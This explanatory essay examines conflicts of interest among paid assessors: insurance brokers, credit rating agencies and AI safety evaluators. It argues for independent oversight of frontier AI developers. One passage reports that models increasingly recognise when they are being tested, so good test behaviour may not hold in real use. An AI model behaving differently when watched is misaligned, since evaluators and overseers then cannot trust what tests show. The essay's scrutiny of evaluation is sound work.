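# Can Third Parties Who Are Paid by the Industry Honestly Assess AI Safety?

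## Who assesses risk for others, and who pays them

A third-party assessor is a person or organisation that reports on the risk of a product it neither makes nor uses. Credit rating agencies estimate whether borrowers will repay, accounting firms check companies' books, and testing laboratories examine electrical goods. In the last few years, a small group of organisations has begun similar work on artificial intelligence (AI). They test models for dangerous abilities or review how a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) manages risk.

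In many of these trades, the party under assessment chooses and pays the assessor. This client-pays arrangement is now used in AI too. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators inside the company, but added that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Legislators and companies have proposed many other schemes, from audits of single uses of AI to a public body that approves models before release. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

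### Why outsiders do the assessing

The buyer of a bond or a heart operation cannot see the risk, and the seller, who can see more, has reason to understate it. Brands, warranties and experience help with some products, but Creane, Jeitschko and Sim point out in a paper on labels such as "organic" and "fair trade" that they help much less with credence goods, the economists' term for products whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use.

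Sellers could in theory solve the problem themselves through "unravelling", but in practice the process often stops early. The seller with the best product proves its quality, buyers think worse of every seller who hasn't done so, the next-best seller then discloses too, and so on until only the worst has a reason not to. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the field, cites a study of salad dressings. Before a US labelling law took effect, many makers of fattier dressings didn't disclose the fat content, and the fattiest dressings lost sales once their makers had to disclose it.

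An assessor investigates once for all buyers, who would otherwise each have to repeat the same expensive work, and can read documents that the seller would never publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the same case for AI, where many safety details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

A third party's certification is only as reliable as the checking behind it. TRUSTe, a company that vouched for websites' trustworthiness, issued its seals without much verification. Dranove and Jin cite evidence that sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one.

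### Six kinds of assessor

The word "assessor" covers several trades with different products and different readers.

| Assessor | What it produces | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | Advice on which policy or other product to buy, and a deal with the seller | The buyer who takes the advice |
| Rater | A grade on a common scale, such as AAA for a bond | Investors, and regulators whose rules refer to the grade |
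| Auditor | An opinion on whether an organisation's statements are accurate or its practices meet a standard | Shareholders, lenders, regulators |
| Evaluator | Test results and findings on what an AI model can do or tends to do | The developer, governments, the public |
| Certifier | A yes or no on whether a product meets a standard | Buyers and authorities that insist on a certificate |
| Insurer | A price for carrying the risk, with conditions | The policyholder, and anyone who reads the price as a signal |

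An insurer differs somewhat from the other assessors because it loses its own money when it underestimates a risk. For AI, the most important distinction is between evaluators and certifiers. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, wrote in an early discussion of third-party testing that the science was too immature for evaluations to certify a system as safe. An evaluator's report that a model failed to build a weapon in a given test describes only the result of that test and does not certify the model as safe. Developers also ask outsiders for different kinds of work. OpenAI distinguishes independent evaluations from reviews of its own methods and from sessions in which subject experts probe a model directly.

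### Four ways a report can bend

An assessor has a conflict of interest when it gains by reporting something other than what it believes. Money or dependence can create such a conflict in four ways, and a single assessor may face all of them.

A client that picks its assessor can drop one who reports findings it would rather not receive or see published. It can also ask several assessors for a view, then hire or publish the most favourable. This practice, known as assessor shopping, distorts the record even if nobody lies. Suppose three honest raters each miss the truth by a random, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of one grade. If the client publishes only the highest of their three grades, it will be about 0.85 of a grade too high on average.

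**Some assessors' pay depends on the result or on the deal closing.** A broker who earns a commission only when the client buys has a reason to find the policy suitable. A rating agency typically charges a percentage of the bond issue (Lynch 2009, *Deeply and Persistently Conflicted*), so it earns more when a large issue goes ahead.

An accounting firm may earn more from consulting for a company than from auditing it. The company can then punish an unwelcome audit by cancelling the consulting contract, which attracts far less notice than dismissing the auditor.

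**Continued access or goodwill.** An assessor can depend on a client that pays it nothing. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluator METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that companies open their unreleased models voluntarily, so testers have to stay on their "good side". Individual staff can also depend on a developer if they hope to work there. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises an independence standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, because its checklist covers current employment by the developer but not pending job offers. He also doubts that the standard can deal with future access at all.

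*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to refuse any reward that depends on their findings and any other significant business with the developer. It also calls for funding that would continue after an unfavorable report. It does not call for someone other than the developer to choose the evaluator.

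Stahl and Strausz argue in *Certification and Market Transparency* that a market can be better informed when sellers pay for certification than when buyers do. When good sellers can buy a certificate, buyers learn something from its absence. A certifier that sells to buyers gains from keeping quality hard to judge, because that uncertainty leads buyers to pay for an inspection. The argument concerns what certifiers choose to reveal, and it gives little reassurance if the certificate is false.

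### Bias, error and lack of access

A wrong report is weak evidence that the assessor was dishonest. In *Measuring Audit Quality*, Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng quote DeAngelo's widely used 1981 definition of audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. An auditor needs competence and access to discover a breach, and honesty to report it.

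An assessor's ability to find faults and its honesty in reporting them need separate treatment. In a hypothetical case, an assessor finds 40% of serious faults and reports 75% of those, so readers learn of 30% of all serious faults. If the assessor reported everything it found, that share would rise only to 40%. If it instead found twice as many faults and still reported 75% of them, the share would rise to 60%.

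Lynch lists thin research, weak analysis and good-faith mistakes as the ordinary causes of error in credit ratings. AI evaluators can also err because they often see very little of the models they assess. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators could only send a model questions and read its answers, as any user can. Testers told Axios that they sometimes get days of access, through a single connection with usage caps, when they used to get weeks.

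The direction of an assessor's mistakes is a rough guide to whether they come from bias or honest error. Honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the truth, while biased ones favour whoever has the power to reward the assessor. The test is imperfect, because a client that publishes only the most favourable of several honest reports produces the same pattern. The causes of bias and error can also reinforce each other. An assessor anxious to please can look less hard, and Chan considers the short evaluation windows and limited access a consequence of evaluators' dependence on the companies.

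### When a false clean report pays

Suppose now that the assessor has found the fault and must decide whether to report it. A false clean report tempts when

q·V + B > p·L

Here q is the added chance that an adverse finding loses the client, V is the value of that client's future business, and B is any payment that depends on a favourable result. The chance that a false report is discovered is p, and L is what the assessor loses if it is. This follows Lynch's argument that reputation changes behaviour only when the extra cost of biasing a rating exceeds the extra benefit.

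Suppose a hypothetical assessor has V = $4 million, q = 0.5, B = 0, p = 0.05 and L = $20 million. A false report protects $2 million of expected business and carries an expected loss of $1 million, so it pays. The table changes one term at a time. All figures are illustrative.

| Change | q·V + B | p·L | Does a false report pay? | What could bring the change about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.0m | $1.0m | Yes | – |
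| q falls to 0.2 | $0.8m | $1.0m | No | Someone other than the client appoints the assessor |
| V falls to $1.5m | $0.75m | $1.0m | No | A single term without renewal; a ban on selling the client other services |
| B rises to $1m | $3.0m | $1.0m | Yes, by more | A success fee; a ban would return B to zero |
| p rises to 0.15 | $2.0m | $3.0m | No | Back-checks, in which someone else repeats part of the work |
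| L rises to $50m | $2.0m | $2.5m | No | Legal liability, or loss of a licence |

A ban on success fees is probably the easiest reform to agree on, but it wouldn't change this assessor's incentives, because B was already zero. Modest changes can work in combination. With q at 0.35 and p at 0.075, the assessor gains $1.4 million from a false report and risks $1.5 million. Disclosing the conflict doesn't directly change any of the five terms. It may warn readers, but Dranove and Jin cite research in which people discounted conflicted advice too little and advisers felt freer to exaggerate after disclosing their conflicts.

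The inequality simplifies by treating the assessor as a single decision-maker who calculates gains and losses. Many people will report a fault even when doing so harms them, and others bias their judgement without noticing. A firm's gains and losses may also differ from those of its staff. If an evaluator has a job offer from the developer, the job counts towards B, while most of L falls on the employer they would leave.

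### The reputation argument

Assessors usually answer such worries by pointing to their reputation. They argue that if their reports proved unreliable, readers would stop trusting them, clients would stop paying for them and the business would fail, so no single fee could be worth a lie. Philip Laskawy, a retired chairman of the accounting firm Ernst & Young, made this argument about consulting fees in Knowledge at Wharton's *Do High Consulting Fees Compromise the Independence of CPA Firms*, saying that partners would generally never approve something improper for a large fee because the firm's reputation mattered too much. *Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2014) supports the idea with a formal model in which reputation keeps ratings sound even though issuers pay for them.

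In the terms above, the claim is that L is much larger than V. That is plausible for an assessor with many clients. Suppose that an assessor would lose all N of its clients if exposed, each worth V, so that L = N·V, and that B is zero. Honesty is then more profitable when N exceeds q/p. With q at 0.5 and p at 0.05, the assessor needs more than ten clients. The invented assessor had the equivalent of five, and an AI evaluator that works only for frontier developers may not find many more.

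The argument also works only if p is reasonably high and the loss comes reasonably soon. If exposure comes ten years later and the assessor discounts the future at 10% a year, the $20 million loss is worth about $7.7 million today, and p·L drops below $0.4 million. The argument is weaker still for rare harms. If a hidden fault has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an accident each year, and only an accident would expose the report, p over ten years is about 1%. Even after an accident, the assessor can plead bad luck, since a forecast of low risk is compatible with an occasional disaster. For this reason, Lynch doubts that investors notice any but the grossest errors in ratings.

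Concern for reputation does not always keep a paid assessor honest. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, model a rating agency that rates complex products alongside other work. Reputation disciplines the agency only while enough of its income comes from the other work. Once complex products become a major source of income, the agency is certain to inflate its ratings when its reputation is good enough. The effect of reputation also depends on whose opinion counts. Vehicle inspectors may gain customers if they are known for easy passes on smog checks, which is why many motor vehicle departments test them anonymously, as Dranove and Jin note. Bouvard and Levy (2018) reach a similar result in theory, finding that a certifier's concern for its reputation may lead it to supply worse information. *Intermediaries Revisited* contrasts the prediction that certifiers who stay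 in business for the long run should be nearly infallible with the alleged laxity and self-dealing of even the most established ones.

So reputation is a real restraint, but its force depends on how readily the world finds out.

### What an AI safety assessment covers

Brundage and colleagues propose that an assessment of a frontier developer cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour; theft of or tampering with models and data; and harms from interacting with AI, such as emotional dependence. They would have the assessor examine the company's safety decisions and internal use of its models as well as the models it sells. Errors in such assessments may stay hidden for a long time, partly because the gravest outcomes are rare or have not yet happened. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence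 among the common flaws in safety reasoning. Chan told Axios that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to use. Developers also change their systems after the test, in which case a later failure does not show that the original report was wrong. Readers cannot easily compare reports either, because the field lacks technical standards and most contracts are confidential. If a report does not mention a danger, an outsider often cannot tell whether the evaluator looked for it.

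## Insurance brokers and contingent commissions

Insurance brokers give advice that clients can rarely check, and the insurers they recommend often pay them for it. A factory owner who needs liability cover hires a broker to approach several insurers, compare their offers and recommend one. The broker owes the client a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to serve the client's interests loyally. In *The 2004 Insurance Broker Investigations*, a briefing for the US Congress, Webel (2004) notes that brokers can matter most when the cover is complicated or unusual. The client also has the least to compare the advice with in those cases.

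### How a broker earns money

Some clients pay their broker a fee. More often the insurer pays the broker a commission out of the client's premium. An insurer may also pay a contingent commission, which depends on how much business the broker brings or how profitable that business turns out to be. Epstein (2007), in *Contingent Commissions in Insurance*, cites averages of 10–11% of the premium for ordinary commissions and 1–2% for contingent ones.

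Suppose Insurer X offers to cover the factory for $1 million a year and Insurer Y offers identical cover for $1.05 million. Only Y pays contingent commissions, at 2% of the premium. The figures are invented, but the rates are close to the averages Epstein cites.

| How the broker earns its money | Income if the client picks X | Income if the client picks Y | Broker's gain from Y |
|---|---|---|---|
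| Fixed fee from the client | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| 10% commission | $100,000 | $105,000 | $5,000 |
| 10% commission, plus 2% from Y | $100,000 | $126,000 | $26,000 |
| 12% commission, no contingent payments | $120,000 | $126,000 | $6,000 |

With the contingent commission, the broker gains $26,000 by recommending a policy that costs its client an extra $50,000. Ordinary commissions also favour the more expensive policy, though by less. Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *The War On Contingent Commissions* argues that ordinary commissions divide the broker's loyalties in the same way, because the seller still pays the buyer's adviser, and that market forces limit the conflict. But if every insurer pays about 10%, the broker has little reason to prefer one insurer to another. The form of payment matters even if the total does not change. As the last row shows, a broker that lost its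 contingent commissions and raised its ordinary rate to 12% would earn as much as before from Y, but would gain only $6,000 by recommending it.

A volume target can make the temptation much larger. Webel reports that brokers allegedly earned higher commissions once they reached certain targets. Suppose Y pays its 2% on all the broker's business for the year, but only if the total reaches $50 million, and the broker has placed $49.5 million by December. Placing the factory's policy with Y would bring the total to $50.55 million and earn the broker about $1.01 million, roughly twenty times what the client loses. An average of 1–2% of premiums is therefore a poor guide to how much a contract can influence a single recommendation.

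### The case against Marsh

On 14 October 2004, New York attorney general Eliot Spitzer sued Marsh & McLennan, the world's largest insurance broker by revenue. In the complaint, he accused Marsh of fraud and also attacked contingent commissions, which were lawful and common throughout the industry.

The fraud was bid-rigging. According to the complaint, Marsh decided in advance which insurer should win a client's business and asked other insurers to submit higher bids. Some of them made sham presentations so that the client would believe the insurers were competing. When the insurer CNA declined to bid, Marsh allegedly invented a bid for it. Two executives at the insurer AIG and one at ACE pleaded guilty to related criminal charges.

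A broker could steer clients without false bids by recommending the insurer that paid it the most. Spitzer told the Senate's *Hearing on Insurance Brokerage Practices* (2004) that brokers also punished insurers that refused to pay, by sending business elsewhere. He described agreements, some proposed and some in force, under which Marsh would not seek rival offers when a client's policy came up for renewal. Some brokers also demanded that insurers buy reinsurance, which covers insurers' own risks, through them, earning the brokers another commission.

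Marsh had a separate unit to negotiate and collect contingent commissions, and took in $845 million from them in 2003. That was 9% of its $9.4 billion in global revenue from brokerage, consulting and related services, as listed in Webel's table, and would be a larger share of brokerage revenue alone. Based on the same table, the share was about 3% for Aon and 4% for Willis and Arthur J. Gallagher, three other large brokers. Spitzer called the $845 million "almost pure profit" because, in his view, Marsh did little or nothing for insurers in return.

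Spitzer argued that the commissions led to the fraud, because a broker that had promised an insurer a certain volume of business had to deliver it. Webel also thought they could have been a major motive. But many brokers took contingent commissions, and Epstein points out that the payments require neither secrecy nor collusion. No one established how much steering cost clients. Epstein knew of little or no systematic research comparing what clients paid when brokers disclosed the commissions and when they did not.

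Marsh settled in January 2005, agreeing to pay $850 million over four years into a fund for its clients. This was roughly what it had earned from contingent commissions in 2003 alone. It also gave up such commissions and agreed to take only one fee or commission on each policy, which the client would have to approve. Aon, Willis and Gallagher signed similar agreements. Epstein thought the sum was badly calculated. He thought Marsh should have repaid three times the amount by which rigged bids raised prices, as antitrust law provides, and nothing for commissions that it had disclosed and earned without rigging.

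The affair only partly supports the argument that reputation keeps advisers honest. Marsh & McLennan's shares lost nearly half their value within days of the suit, but it took a prosecutor to expose the firm, even though many clients already had doubts. Epstein cites a survey from May 2004, five months before the suit, in which fewer than 20% of insurance buyers at 330 companies found their brokers' disclosure of contingent commissions entirely adequate. In another survey that November, with 684 respondents and a 16% response rate, 57% believed their brokers did not fully disclose their income, yet nearly two-thirds were not yet considering a change of broker. Epstein suggests that the clients who stayed may not have suffered much harm. They may also have seen little point in leaving when other large brokers took the same payments.

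### What insurers get for the money

The best defence of contingent commissions is that they can give insurers more reason to trust what brokers say about clients. An insurer that bids for an unfamiliar factory has to guess how many claims the factory will make. If five insurers bid, the one with the most optimistic guess tends to win, and then finds that it has charged too little. Economists call this the winner's curse, and careful insurers allow for it by quoting higher premiums. The broker often knows the factory better than any of the insurers, but it has a reason to describe every client as safe. Cummins and Doherty (2006), in *The Economics of Insurance Intermediaries*, argue that contingent commissions can solve this problem by aligning the broker's interests with the insurer's. If the broker earns less when a client's claims are high, insurers can put more trust in its description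 and quote lower premiums.

Suppose half of all factories each cost an insurer $600,000 a year in claims and the other half each cost $900,000, but the insurer cannot tell which are which. Ignoring its other costs, it has to charge every factory $750,000. If brokers report the risks truthfully, the safer factories pay $600,000 and the more dangerous ones pay $900,000. The safer factories no longer subsidise the others, and all the owners have more reason to prevent accidents.

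But the owner of the dangerous factory also hired a broker, and that broker's honesty costs the owner $150,000. The owner has no right to hide the danger, since the law obliges policyholders to disclose material facts about their risks. Still, the example shows that a profit-based commission makes the broker honest with the insurer, but not necessarily with the client. An insurer also makes more profit when a client pays too much for a policy or collects too little on a claim, and a broker who shares that profit gains too.

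Commissions based on volume are harder to justify. An insurer can't tell directly from the amount of business a broker brings whether the broker described its clients truthfully, and Epstein finds these contracts "somewhat puzzling", since a plain volume discount would seem to serve the same purpose. The Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee's *Statement on the Insurance Brokerage Scandal* (2004) gives two reasons for them. One factory may have a bad year by chance, so an insurer needs many clients from the same broker before it can judge the broker's record. Larger volumes also lower the insurer's cost per policy, which helps the broker negotiate better terms. *Contingent Commissions and the Management of the Independent Agency* (2016) summarises research by Focht, Richter and Schiller, who argue that agencies use contingent commissions to exploit their market power, because an insurer that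 refuses to pay loses business to one that does. Marsh and Aon had 54% of the world brokerage market in 2002, by an estimate that Spitzer quoted, so few insurers could risk offending them.

Cummins and Doherty also find that policyholders ultimately pay for both kinds of commission through their premiums. Clients therefore gain overall only if more competitive bidding saves them more than the commissions add. Whether it does is "a matter of debate", according to an earlier version of the paper quoted in PIA National's *Wharton Study Finds Contingent Commissions Necessary, Agents Essential to Industry* (2005). The two economists added that contingent commissions help new insurers break into the market, and that brokers would be foolish to risk their main income for a payment that is only 4–5% of their revenue. That last argument is weaker when a volume target makes one recommendation worth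 a million dollars to the broker.

The American Insurance Association, a trade body for insurers, paid for that earlier version. One industry critic dismissed it as "bogus", according to PropertyCasualty360's *AIA-funded study says bonus system might stimulate competitive bidding* (2005). The funding is a fair reason for caution, but it doesn't refute the argument about information, and a sponsor is very unlikely to have asked for a finding that clients bear the cost.

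Epstein accepts much of the economic defence and concludes that the case for a ban is "not proven". He would require disclosure instead. A broker can tell one client about a commission without revealing anything useful to competitors. A company can ask about such payments when it invites brokers to bid for its business, and a broker that lies commits ordinary fraud. Large companies often use several brokers and can compare their prices. Epstein is less confident about consumers. He cites a 2004 US Federal Trade Commission study that found that disclosing mortgage brokers' pay confused borrowers and would lead many to choose more expensive loans.

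### Commissions and disclosure in India

Some of the best field evidence on advice paid by commission comes from Indian life insurance. In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013) trained people to pose as customers, visit insurance agents and ask for a recommendation. Unlike brokers, each agent sold only one insurer's policies, but the agents could choose which type to recommend.

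The main choice was between term insurance, which pays out only if the customer dies within a set period, and whole-life or endowment policies, which combine insurance with savings. For a customer who wanted protection, term insurance plus a savings account was far better value. One popular endowment policy cost 25,186 rupees a year for 16 years. A customer could instead buy a similar amount of term cover for 2,767 rupees a year and save the difference in government certificates that paid 8%. After 25 years, the savings alone would be worth 50% more than the endowment policy.

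Agents earned much more from selling the more expensive product. At one Indian bank that sold insurance, first-year commissions could reach 35% of the premium on savings policies and 25% on term policies. At those rates, an agent would earn about 8,800 rupees on the endowment policy and 690 on the term policy, based on the two premiums above.

In the main experiment, the mystery shoppers made 557 visits. In 258 of them, the shopper asked for affordable protection, which made term insurance the suitable choice. Only 5% of agents recommended term insurance alone to these customers, and 74% recommended only a whole-life policy. Agents for state-owned insurers were even less likely than others to recommend any term insurance.

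Competition improved the advice a little. Some shoppers who needed term insurance told agents they had heard that whole-life insurance might suit them. When they named a friend as the source, 9% of agents recommended some term insurance, compared with 19% when they named a rival agent. Most of these agents proposed it in addition to a whole-life policy.

On 1 July 2010 the Indian regulator began to require agents to disclose their commissions on one product, a savings policy that invests in shares. Agents already had to disclose the total charges, so the rule only added how much of that money went to the agent. Anagol and colleagues compared 149 visits to agents before the rule with 108 after it. In every visit, the shopper began by asking about the share-based policy. The proportion of agents who recommended only that policy fell from 83% to 55%. Recommendations of whole-life policies alone,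 which also paid high commissions but were not covered by the rule, rose from 15% to 39%. Agents hardly ever recommended term insurance in either period.

Visits were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after the rule, and the later ones included more agents of the state-owned insurer. Adjusting for this and other differences shrank the fall from about 25 percentage points to 19. The fall was large among the state insurer's agents but small and statistically uncertain among private insurers' agents. The study also had no comparison group of agents on fixed salaries, so it cannot show how much of the bad advice came from commissions. A survey of agents in the published version, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017), suggests that limited knowledge of the products also played a part. Still, the rule changed only what agents had to disclose about their pay, and it led many of them to recommend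 a product whose commission they did not have to disclose. A disclosure rule that leaves out close substitutes may mostly shift the conflict of interest to those products.

### Can disclosure make advice worse?

An adviser who has disclosed a conflict of interest may also give more biased advice than one who has kept it secret. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the fullest account. The 147 student participants acted as advisers or estimators. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed how much it held. They earned more for accurate guesses.

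Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and the experimenters told only some of the estimators about this. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Advice compared with the adviser's own private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses, disclosed | $16.48 | Within $1 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 higher |
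| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 higher |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount what they say, or because they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

Listeners may discount such advice too little because people struggle to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment in the dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. Their answers still moved toward the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference.

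A guessing game among students lacks much of what might restrain a professional. Later experiments added some of these restraints and found that disclosure helped. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three of these experiments. Koch and Schmidt found less bias when advisers could build a reputation and listeners learned how good the advice had been. Church and Kuang found less bias when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sah found less when advisers worked under a strong norm of putting clients first.

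Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. In Koch and Schmidt's version, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, so any advice outside it was clearly a lie. Cain is defending his own result, since he helped run the original experiment, but Church and Kuang concede much of the point. Their system was certain to punish bad advice once the listener asked for a penalty, whereas in many real settings nobody can tell bias from bad luck. An insurance broker can usually blame bad luck for a poor recommendation.

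Disclosure may do more good when advisers can avoid the conflict altogether, according to work by Sah and Loewenstein described in the Association for Psychological Science's *No Conflict*. An adviser who can turn down a payment may do so to be able to tell clients that there is nothing to disclose. Willis gave clients a similar assurance after the New York investigation, telling them in writing that it would not accept contingent commissions from insurers.

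### The end of the ban

The ban on contingent commissions applied only to firms that had signed agreements, so smaller brokers could keep taking them. Insurance Journal (2006) reported that New York made a first exception for Marsh in August 2006. The firm could again accept contingent commissions from insurers for which it acted as a managing agent or underwriting manager, roles in which it worked for the insurer. Gallagher later won permission from Illinois regulators to resume the payments, while the ban still applied to Marsh, Aon and Willis.

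In February 2010 officials in New York, Illinois and Connecticut lifted the ban on those three as well. They said that the firms had complied with the agreements and that it was time for "a level playing field", according to Insurance Journal (2010). The large brokers had long complained about competing with smaller firms that were never banned, according to ProgramBusiness' *Marsh Won't Take Contingent Commissions for US Clients*. Regulators could also have levelled the field by extending the ban to all brokers, but that would have required a general rule, and the original ban came from settlements with a few firms.

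The new terms replaced the ban with disclosure rules. The three brokers had to describe their role in a transaction and how they earned their money, but they had to give details only if the client asked, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Big brokerages strike deal to allow contingency fee payments by carriers* (2010). They also had to continue their training against the old abuses. The Risk and Insurance Management Society, which represents corporate insurance buyers, objected that the disclosure rules did not protect clients adequately. In a statement in ProgramBusiness' *RIMS Disappointed in Decision to Allow Resumed Contingent Commissions* (2010), it argued that the earlier investigations had proved that brokers could manipulate contingent commissions at their clients' expense.

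The brokers did not all return to contingent commissions at once. Marsh said that its core broking business in the United States and Canada would still refuse them, although other parts of the company would take them. McQuillian and Whitaker (2010), two lawyers at Mayer Brown, reported that Willis was still refusing them for the time being and that Aon had not announced a position. PropertyCasualty360's *8 major brokers start accepting contingents again with one exception* (2010) reported that by the end of the year one broker was still keeping to the ban voluntarily and using this in its marketing.

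## Credit rating agencies and mortgage securities

Credit rating agencies publish their ratings for all investors to use. Before 2008, investors around the world relied on these ratings to buy mortgage securities that few of them could analyse. The agencies gave most of these securities their top grade, and the banks that created the securities paid the agencies' fees. When US house prices fell, the agencies had to downgrade thousands of the securities they had rated highest.

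### What a rating is and who pays for it

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a debt is to be repaid. S&P and Fitch use a scale that runs from AAA through AA, A and BBB down to D, for default. Plus and minus signs mark the steps in between, known as notches. Moody's has a similar scale, but its grades also reflect how much lenders would lose in a default. Grades of BBB- and above count as "investment grade".

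John Moody sold the first ratings in a printed volume in 1909. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found that they moved bond yields even though no regulation referred to them, so investors must have learned something from them. For decades investors paid for ratings. Moody's began charging issuers, the companies and banks that sell the debt, in 1970, and S&P did the same in 1974. This "issuer-pays" system meant that agencies no longer lost sales when investors passed ratings on to others who hadn't paid. It also let issuers choose who rated them. An agency usually earned its full fee only if the issuer used its rating, and an issuer that disliked a preliminary rating could leave for a small break-up fee or none.

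### How risky loans became AAA securities

In March 2006 Goldman Sachs was selling securities backed by 3,949 subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit records. *Credit Ratings Failures and Policy Options* (Pagano and Volpin, 2010) uses the deal to show how mortgages were turned into securities. A trust held the loans, worth $881 million, and divided the claims on them into 17 classes called tranches. Borrowers' payments went to the senior tranches first, and losses fell on the lowest tranche first. The five senior tranches, which made up almost 80% of the total, all had AAA ratings.

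Such a structure can make some of the securities much safer than the loans behind them, but only if the loans don't all default together. In a hypothetical pool of 100 equal loans, each loan has a 10% chance of default, and lenders recover nothing after a default. The lower tranches absorb the first 20 defaults, so the senior 80% loses money only if at least 21 loans default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is about 0.08%, or one in 1,200, so an agency could plausibly rate the senior tranche AAA.

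Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that house prices fall across the country, and that each borrower has a 37% chance of default if they fall and a 7% chance otherwise. The average is still 10% (0.1 × 37% + 0.9 × 7%), so nobody could spot the difference by looking at the loans one by one. But the senior tranche now loses money almost every time house prices fall, or about 10% of the time. That makes it more than a hundred times riskier than in the first calculation, and about as likely to suffer a loss as any single loan in the pool.

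Banks then repeated the process with collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which pool bonds or tranches from earlier deals and divide the pool into new tranches. Suppose a bank buys the tranche that absorbs the 16th to 20th defaults from each of 100 pools like the one above. If all defaults are independent, each of these tranches has about a 4% chance of a loss, and a senior tranche backed by them looks almost riskless. If house prices fall everywhere, about 37 loans default in each pool and all 100 tranches lose their entire value. The CDO's AAA investors lose everything, whereas AAA investors in the original pools lose about a fifth of their money.

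Actual CDOs were exposed to this danger. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz examined more than 500 CDOs from 2005 to 2007 that held other structured securities (tranches of pooled debt). On average, 70% of these CDOs' assets were securities backed by home loans, and another 19% were tranches of other CDOs that also depended on housing.

### The downgrades

Pagano and Volpin quote a figure from the head of Goldman Sachs that in January 2008 only 12 companies in the world had a AAA rating, but 64,000 structured securities did. Moody's downgraded structured securities 8,109 times in 2007 and 36,880 times in the first nine months of 2008. Almost a third of the 2008 downgrades were of AAA securities, and the average cut was 5.8 notches. In the recession of 2000–2001, Moody's had downgraded more than 30% of corporate bonds, but by only 1.8 notches on average. By February 2009,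 financial institutions had written off $218 billion on CDOs of structured securities alone.

The agencies may have bent their standards to please clients, clients may have picked the most generous of several honest ratings, or the agencies' rating models may simply have been bad. All three could have happened at once, but each would call for a different remedy.

### Catering to clients

The most direct evidence that agencies bent their standards comes from comparing their ratings with their own models. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, obtained one large agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. The share of each CDO that the agency rated AAA was, on average, 12.1 percentage points larger than the AAA share under its model, and 84% of the adjustments were upward. In the fifth of deals with the lowest AAA share under the model,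 the agency raised that share from 42.6% to 69.4%, while in the fifth with the highest, it added almost nothing.

Factors that can justify departing from a model's result, such as a skilled manager or insurance on the deal, didn't explain the analysts' adjustments. Deals with larger adjustments later received more downgrades.

Competition for business explains many of the inflated ratings. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2012) studied 724 CDOs that both Moody's and S&P had rated. The agencies' estimates of default probability for the same deal differed by 30% on average, yet their published AAA ratings almost always matched. When Moody's assumptions supported 10% more AAA debt than S&P's did, S&P allowed about 4% more than its own model supported. The agency that had privately judged a deal riskier also tended to downgrade it further later. The agencies therefore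 seem to have had doubts that they left out of their ratings.

Agencies also favoured some clients over others. In *Structured Debt Ratings*, Efing and Hau (2015) used 672 deals, most of them European, to compare the ratings that the same issuer received from agencies to which it gave more or less business. They converted each set of ratings into the extra interest that investors would normally demand. When an issuer gave an agency one standard deviation more business, that figure fell by 41%, or about 4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). On an average-sized deal of $2.1 billion, this would save the issuer roughly $830,000 a year if investors believed the ratings. The effect was larger for complex deals and during the boom of 2004–2006. The comparison would not detect an agency that inflated ratings equally for all its clients.

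*Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011) found signs that investors suspected large issuers of receiving inflated ratings. During the boom, mortgage securities from large issuers paid about 0.15 percentage points more interest than similar securities with the same rating from small issuers. The suspicion was justified, because by April 2009 the prices of the large issuers' securities had fallen about 10% further.

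### Choosing the best of several ratings

Published ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest, because the issuer can pick the highest one. In the earlier example of three honest raters, the highest rating was 0.85 grades too high on average. Honest opinions vary more when a security is complex, which increases this bias. If the raters' errors double, the bias doubles too, to 1.7 grades. The economists Skreta and Veldkamp make this argument, and Pagano and Volpin use it to explain why ratings failed for structured securities in particular.

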